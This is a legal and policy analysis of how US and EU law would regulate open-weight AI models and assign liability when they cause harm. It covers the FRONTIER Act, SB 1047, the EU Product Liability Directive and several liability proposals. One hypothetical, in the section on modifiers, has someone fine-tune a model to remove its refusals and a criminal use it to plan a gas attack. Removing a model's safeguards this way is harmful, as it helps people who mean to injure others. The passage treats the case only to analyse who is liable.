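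According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the commerce secretary could suspend the development, deployment or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90 days, and renewal would require a new finding. Such an order could stop a developer from publishing weights but could not recall copies already downloaded.

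The compute threshold may be a more serious weakness. The bill requires officials to consider improvements in algorithms when they review the threshold, but allows them only to raise it. If developers need less compute each year to reach a given capability, officials would have to lower the threshold to keep covering the same risks. The bill would also stop states from imposing new transparency, audit and incident-reporting duties on developers for catastrophic risk in frontier AI. Depending on how courts read "frontier AI", states might be unable to cover the models that the federal threshold misses.

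The federal attorney general and participating state attorneys general would enforce the FRONTIER Act through penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, and up to $10 million for defying an emergency order. State laws of general application would still apply, so people could presumably still sue over harm. An earlier draft shielded outside auditors from liability, according to the IAPP article, but the summary of the July bill mentions no shield for them or for open-weight developers.

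Obernolte defends the bill as focused on the largest developers and most advanced models, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the bill overrides state safeguards and lacks a channel for whistleblowers. The bill went to House committees on July 23 and is still pending there, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*.

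The Senate draft is less certain. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays Reuters reporting that John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a duty of care that would require companies to design products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The commerce secretary might be able to demand proof that companies had taken reasonable steps, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). For an open-weight developer, nearly all of those steps come before release, so compliance would depend largely on whether the final text recognises testing and withholding a model as ways to meet the duty. Reuters named Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, whose best models are closed, as the American companies with models advanced enough to be covered.

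The draft would override state AI laws. On September 16, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups urged senators to keep those laws, let the government set binding standards and require independent audits. The SAFE AI Act would set minimum rules and leave states free to go further, according to its sponsors' outline, the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The outline also includes civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models. The sponsors were still collecting comments on the legislative text in November.

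S. 2938 and H.R. 8094 are the two bills that deal with openness directly. Legisletter's *S. 2938* explains that nobody could deploy a model trained with more than 10^26 operations without taking part in an Energy Department evaluation programme, and that an open-source release would count as deployment. H.R. 8094, by contrast, would exempt "fully open-source" models from Federal Trade Commission rules on disclosing information about training data and algorithms. Legisletter's *H.R. 8094* notes that the exemption could sharpen the debate over what "fully open-source" means. If it requires published training data, few of the leading downloadable models would qualify, but the exemption would make sense, because a developer that has published its data and code has already disclosed most of the information the rules are meant to make public.

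### Rewarding open releases

Companies that publish weights have mostly asked Congress for restraint. In the summer of 2026, Nvidia, Microsoft and more than 250 other organisations signed a letter arguing that open-weight models widen access, strengthen competition, give users more control and help security. Slater reports that they asked for targeted measures against real risks instead of sweeping restrictions. A duty to test the most capable models could fit that request, depending on what counts as sweeping. Some legislators want to go further and promote American open models. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) reported in September on a bill that would do this and publicise the risks of Chinese models.

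The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes that laboratories claiming a safe harbour from antitrust law be required to release capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after each one passes an independent risk evaluation. Leading laboratories want this protection so that they can cooperate against security threats, including the theft and copying of their models. Latta (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, drafted such a protection for companies that exchange information or coordinate to reduce AI security risks.

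This would reward openness without lifting any safety duty, and it would require evaluation before release. It also addresses the practical complaint that American releases are too irregular for other developers to plan around. But laboratories withhold even older models partly because they fear that rivals will copy them by training on their outputs. They might decide that antitrust protection is not worth releasing the models for, and then the public would get neither the models nor the cooperation on security. A fixed schedule would also put pressure on evaluators to approve a model on time.

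### The First Amendment

Any power to block a release might face a constitutional challenge, since publishing weights could count as speech. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. That reasoning is harder to apply to weights, which are billions of numbers that people don't read. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, conclude that the First Amendment probably protects model algorithms but not weights. They still regard a restriction on open release as a prior restraint, meaning an official act that stops publication in advance. Courts are very suspicious of prior restraints. A typical release also includes code and documentation, which have a better claim to protection than the weights.

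Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the First Amendment status of weights unclear but still recommends building constitutional protections into any licensing system. The Supreme Court described such protections in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case. The censor must bear the burden of proof, any restraint before a court rules must be brief, and the court must rule promptly.

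The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders meet part of this standard. They expire, the commerce secretary has to justify them at an expedited hearing, and the developer can appeal to a federal court. But the developer has to request the hearing, and 45 days is a long time for a restraint that no judge has approved. S. 2938 looks harder to defend if weights are speech, because it would hold back all models above the threshold, even those nobody has found dangerous, until their developers complied.

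## How to work out who is liable for harm from a released model

An injured person can still sue over a model that is exempt from AI rules. The right to compensation comes from separate laws that mostly predate AI, and the exemption does not change them.

A defendant is negligent if it owed someone reasonable care, failed to take it, and harmed them as a result. Strict liability makes a defendant pay for harm even if the defendant was careful. A claimant must prove causation, which is the link between the harm and the defendant's conduct or defective product.

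### The EU's new product liability rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products, including software such as AI systems and programs that run in the cloud. A product is defective if it is less safe than the public is entitled to expect. The directive covers products placed on the market on or after December 9, 2026. The original text excluded December 9 itself, but the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) added it. Products placed on the market earlier stay under the 1985 directive. Courts may have to decide whether a fresh download of an older model counts as a new product.

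Only people, not companies, can claim under this directive. They can claim for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property they don't use solely for work, and damage to data they don't use for work at all. Purely financial losses, privacy violations and discrimination don't qualify by themselves. A business that loses money to hackers using an open-weight model therefore has no claim.

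The directive does not apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Supply is commercial if the developer charges a price, or takes personal data and uses them for anything except improving the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. Supply can also be commercial when the software is free of charge. Uploading software to an open repository is not commercial by itself, and supply by a non-profit is in principle not commercial either.

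This exclusion has less effect than it appears to, because a manufacturer is liable only if it placed the product on the market or put it into service, and the directive defines both as commercial acts. Volunteers who release a model under a restrictive licence should therefore escape liability too. Whether the release is commercial matters much more here than the wording of the licence, which can decide whether a developer is exempt under the AI Act.

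Whether a file of weights is a product is less clear. The directive counts AI systems as products, but it treats "mere source code" as information, which is not a product. Weights are neither a complete system nor source code. The text does not settle the question, but a court would probably treat them as software or as a component of the system that runs them.

An AI Act exemption can still make a lawsuit harder for the claimant to win. Courts must presume a defect if the claimant shows that a product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, but fewer of these rules apply to an exempt developer. The defendant must disclose relevant evidence, but it may have little to disclose if it never had to record its tests. If a manufacturer is based outside the EU, the claimant can sue its authorised representative in the EU, but an exempt provider does not have to appoint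 one. This could matter a good deal because so many leading open-weight models come from China. However, the claimant's experts can examine published weights without asking anyone for access.

### National laws and the missing directive

Each member state has to write the directive into its own law by December 9, 2026, and many are late. In August, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) listed only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania as finished. Twelve states had drafts, seven had taken initial steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known progress. Germany's parliament passed its law in October, according to a press release from the governing coalition, *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026) noted that Austria still had no government bill before parliament on December 4. Other states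 may have finished since August.

The delay matters because a directive binds governments, so in a state that has not transposed it into national law, an injured person generally cannot rely on it directly against a company. National judges must still read existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, and the injured person may be able to sue the state for the delay.

National laws will also differ where the directive allows it. Manufacturers are normally not liable for a defect that nobody could have discovered given the scientific knowledge of the time. This defence is promising for a developer whose model turns out to have an unexpected ability. Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to exclude the defence, while Germany keeps it for most products.

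In 2022 the European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, to help people sue for negligence. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the AI's harmful output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes an October debate in which Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that the AI Act was already a full rulebook. But the AI Act is a poor substitute for liability rules because it does not give injured people a right to compensation.

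The Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security rules for digital products, has a middle category that the Product Liability Directive lacks, the "open-source software steward". A steward is an organisation, such as a foundation, that gives sustained support to open-source software intended for commercial use but is not its manufacturer. It must have a cybersecurity policy, cooperate with authorities and report some vulnerabilities and incidents. It does not have to put the software through a manufacturer's conformity assessment, and regulators cannot fine it under the Act, but being a steward is not a defence to a lawsuit. The Act's first reporting duties took effect on September 11, 2026, according to the European Commission's *Safer and more secure digital products* (2026), and most of its other rules apply from December 2027.

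### One injury: volunteers release the model

Suppose a woman asks a language model how to make a cleaning product at home. The mixture it recommends gives off a toxic gas that damages her lungs.

If she downloaded the model from a volunteer group that doesn't charge or collect data, she has no claim against the group under the directive. The directive doesn't affect national negligence law, so she can still sue under that, but she must prove that the volunteers were careless. If the group isn't a legal entity, she may have to sue individual members, who probably can't pay much.

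In the United States, strict product liability applies to commercial sellers and distributors, so it would rarely cover volunteers. To prove negligence, she would have to show that the group owed her a duty of care and that reasonable testing would have revealed the problem. Many open-source licences disclaim liability. Such a disclaimer might weaken her claim if she accepted the licence, though courts are often reluctant to enforce these terms in injury cases. It would not bind a neighbour who also breathed the gas.

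Courts in the US and the EU have also refused to treat bad advice as a defective product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), a US appeals court rejected claims by two people who had picked and eaten poisonous mushrooms after relying on a published guide. The EU's Court of Justice reached a similar result in *KRONE* (2021), about a newspaper column with a harmful health tip. A developer would argue that its model's answer is also just information, while a claimant would argue that the software that produced the answer is defective. In Europe the claimant has the better argument, though an untested one, because the directive expressly holds manufacturers responsible when they design products that can develop unexpected behaviour.

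### A company releases the model to sell hosting

Suppose a company publishes the weights for free and earns money by running the model for customers. If the woman used the paid service, the directive clearly applies. If she downloaded the free copy, the company could argue that it supplied that copy outside its business. That argument looks weak, since the free release advertises the paid service, and the directive gives products supplied in a sponsoring campaign as an example of commercial supply. Still, nobody knows how closely the free copy must be linked to the paid service.

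The company also remains responsible after release. A product stays within the manufacturer's control for as long as the manufacturer can supply updates, and a company that could have fixed a dangerous fault with an update cannot avoid liability by showing that the fault appeared later. It is not responsible if an owner fails to install an update it supplied. For open weights, this suggests that a company should publish a corrected version and announce it widely, even though it can't replace the old copies.

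Under US law she could bring both negligence and product-liability claims. The product-liability claim depends on whether the court considers the model a product and the free download a commercial distribution. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida allowed product-liability claims over a chatbot app to proceed to the extent that they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed. That early ruling concerned a hosted service and does not bind other courts.

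### A manufacturer builds the model into a product

If the model runs inside a home assistant that the woman bought, she can sue the device's manufacturer in the EU because it chose the model and sold the device. She can do so even if volunteers supplied the model for free, but the directive does not cover the volunteers themselves.

If a commercial developer supplied the model, she can sue the developer, the manufacturer or both, and either may have to pay the full amount. The developer has a defence if the fault lies in the device's design or in the manufacturer's instructions.

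This partly answers Engler's fear that product makers would sue open-source developers to shift the blame. The directive gives a manufacturer that has paid compensation a way to recover money only from others who are liable under it, and non-commercial developers are not. A small software company can also agree with the manufacturer in advance that the manufacturer will not seek repayment from it. The company might be able to put that term in its licence, though a court would have to decide whether downloading the model amounts to agreement. The term would not affect the woman's claim.

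American courts would also look first to the device's manufacturer. A component supplier is usually liable only if the component was itself defective or the supplier took a substantial part in integrating it. A developer who never heard of the device has a good argument that it took no part in the integration, so the dispute would be about whether the model was itself defective.

### A modifier removes the safeguards

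In the last case, someone fine-tunes the model to stop it refusing dangerous requests and uploads the new version. A criminal uses it to plan a gas attack, and the woman suffers the same lung damage. She can sue the criminal anywhere, but this is only worthwhile if she can find them and they can pay damages.

Under the directive, a person who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control becomes its manufacturer, but only if they then supply it commercially, so an anonymous hobbyist who uploads a modified model for free does not qualify. Where product safety law sets no other threshold, a modification is substantial if it increases the risk and changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee. Oddly, this may make it harder to hold someone responsible for stripping out a model's refusals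 if a careful developer predicted that people would do so.

The directive's definition of control causes a bigger problem because it covers any modification the manufacturer "authorises or consents to", and an open-source licence authorises everyone to modify the software. Read literally, the definition would make a commercial developer responsible for strangers' versions and take away its defence that the defect arose later. A court might reject that reading because it would punish developers for granting the permissions that make software open source, but a claimant could still argue for it from the text.

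She would still have to show that the product was defective. Under EU law, a manufacturer cannot reduce its liability on the ground that a third party contributed to the harm, for example by exploiting a security flaw. She could argue that refusals anyone can easily remove are comparable to such a flaw. However, the directive's recitals tie foreseeable use to lawful behaviour, and poisoning someone is unlawful.

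In US negligence law, a third party's crime can break the chain of causation, but often does not if the crime was foreseeable. It is easy to foresee that someone will remove a model's refusals, but harder to foresee a particular attack. Courts also do not generally require people to control strangers. In product liability, states differ on whether a foreseeable modification relieves the original maker of liability. The woman must also prove that this model made a difference, even though the criminal might have found the same instructions in a library. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (De Gregorio, 2025) notes that malicious activity is difficult to trace to a specific open-weight model, because users can disable watermarks and keep no records. No US appeals court appears to have decided such a case.

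### California's SB 1047

California nearly settled part of this question by statute. SB 1047, which the legislature passed in August 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million. Before releasing one, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The bill also required developers to take reasonable care to prevent such harm and barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of it. To judge whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court could have compared its safety plan with those of developers of similarly powerful models.

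These duties also covered versions of the model made by other people. Someone who fine-tuned a covered model became the responsible developer only after using at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost of more than $10 million. Otherwise, the new version was a "derivative", and the original developer had to take reasonable care that it would not cause critical harm. Removing refusals costs a tiny fraction of $10 million, so the original developer would have remained responsible in the woman's last case if the attack had been large enough.

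The bill recognised that developers cannot recall published copies of a model, so it required them to be able to shut down only the copies they controlled. Early drafts had been less clear about this, and critics had warned of a "kill switch" that no open-weight developer could build. The legislature also added the $10 million threshold and replaced a duty to provide "reasonable assurance" of safety with the more familiar duty of reasonable care.

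Many open-source advocates were still unhappy. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, argued that developers could not predict every use of a model and that the bill would harm open-source work. De Gregorio objects that a reasonable-care standard favours closed models, because open-weight developers cannot see or control what others do with their models. Supporters replied that negligence law already requires reasonable care. They had a point, but defendants benefit from doubt about whether that care covers strangers' modifications, and the bill removed some of that doubt. The bill gave injured people no new right to sue, but it let the state's attorney general seek penalties of up to 10% of the cost of the training compute for a first violation that caused harm, and up to 30% for later ones.

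Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 in September 2024, mainly because it singled out the most expensive models whether or not anyone used them in risky settings. SB 53, which he signed a year later, requires transparency but contains no duty of reasonable care.

SB 1047 and the AI Act's one-third rule both measure a modification by its compute, which is easy to check but a poor guide to danger. Under the Product Liability Directive, the test is whether the risk changed, which makes more sense for a modification that removes refusals with little compute. However, the person responsible is often anonymous or not acting as a business. A workable division would make modifiers responsible for the risks they add, and the original developer responsible for modifications it could have tested before release.

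### Federal proposals

Two Senate bills from 2025 take opposite approaches. The RISE Act, introduced by Cynthia Lummis, offers developers a safe harbour when professionals such as doctors or lawyers use AI to serve clients. To qualify, a developer must publish a model card and the specification that governs the model's behaviour, explain known failures to users, and keep this information current. It loses the protection if it acts recklessly or commits fraud. An open-weight developer could meet these conditions because it can update the documents without controlling copies of the model. But the safe harbour would not apply in the woman's case, because no professional was involved.

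The AI LEAD Act, a bill from Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would classify AI systems as products and let people sue developers in federal court over defective design or inadequate warnings. Deployers would be liable if they substantially modified a system or deliberately misused it. The bill would settle the American dispute over whether AI is a product, but courts would still have to decide how much a developer must do about modifications it can foresee. The bill does not appear to have become law by early December 2026.

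Attention has moved to AI agents that hack other companies. On October 1, Hawley and Chris Murphy introduced a bill to make the developers and operators of such agents criminally and civilly liable (Graham, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*, 2026). Hawley's position puts him at odds with much of his party and the White House, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026). A week later, Representative Lori Trahan released a draft bill, the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, 2026). The CLAIM Act may be the most relevant of these proposals for people harmed by somebody else's use of a model.

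### Strict liability or protection for releasers

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, argues for strict liability in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). In a negligence case, a court usually asks whether the developer skipped some reasonable precaution. Weil worries that a developer could take every known precaution and still build something too dangerous. Strict liability would make the developer weigh the whole risk. Since no company could pay for a catastrophe, he also proposes compulsory insurance, and punitive damages in smaller cases that could have gone much worse.

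This is persuasive for a company deciding whether to publish a very capable model, because only the company can make that decision and it can't be undone. It is less persuasive for small releasers, because volunteers with no assets can't compensate anyone and insurance might cost more than their whole project. A developer that gives a model away also collects little of the benefit, so making it pay for all the harm could stop releases that do more good than damage.

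De Gregorio prefers a safe harbour for developers who follow good practice in safety evaluation, transparency and release. It would reward precautions that a developer can take. Its value as a deterrent depends on how strict its requirements are, because weak ones would protect developers who had only filled in forms. It would also leave some victims without compensation, such as the woman with damaged lungs if the developer qualified for protection and the criminal had disappeared.

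*On the Modification and Revocation of Open Source Licenses* (Gagnon, Benjamin and colleagues, 2024) proposes licences that would let a developer acting in good faith ban a harmful use of a model, or require everyone to update it or stop using it altogether. The paper gives the example of WizardLM 2, which Microsoft published under an open-source licence and quickly deleted because it had not gone through toxicity testing. People had already copied the model, and Microsoft could not withdraw their rights. Companies with lawyers would probably comply with the proposed licences, which would help in cases like the home assistant, but criminals would not. A developer that reserved these powers might also lose its AI Act exemption, since a qualifying licence has to allow use without restrictions, and might find it harder to argue in court that the model was out of its control.

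Neither approach guarantees that a victim will be compensated when the only party able to pay is protected or was never liable. The Product Liability Directive allows states to set up compensation schemes for such cases, preferably without public money. A levy on commercial developers could fund such a scheme, and the woman would then not have to prove which of several models the criminal had used.
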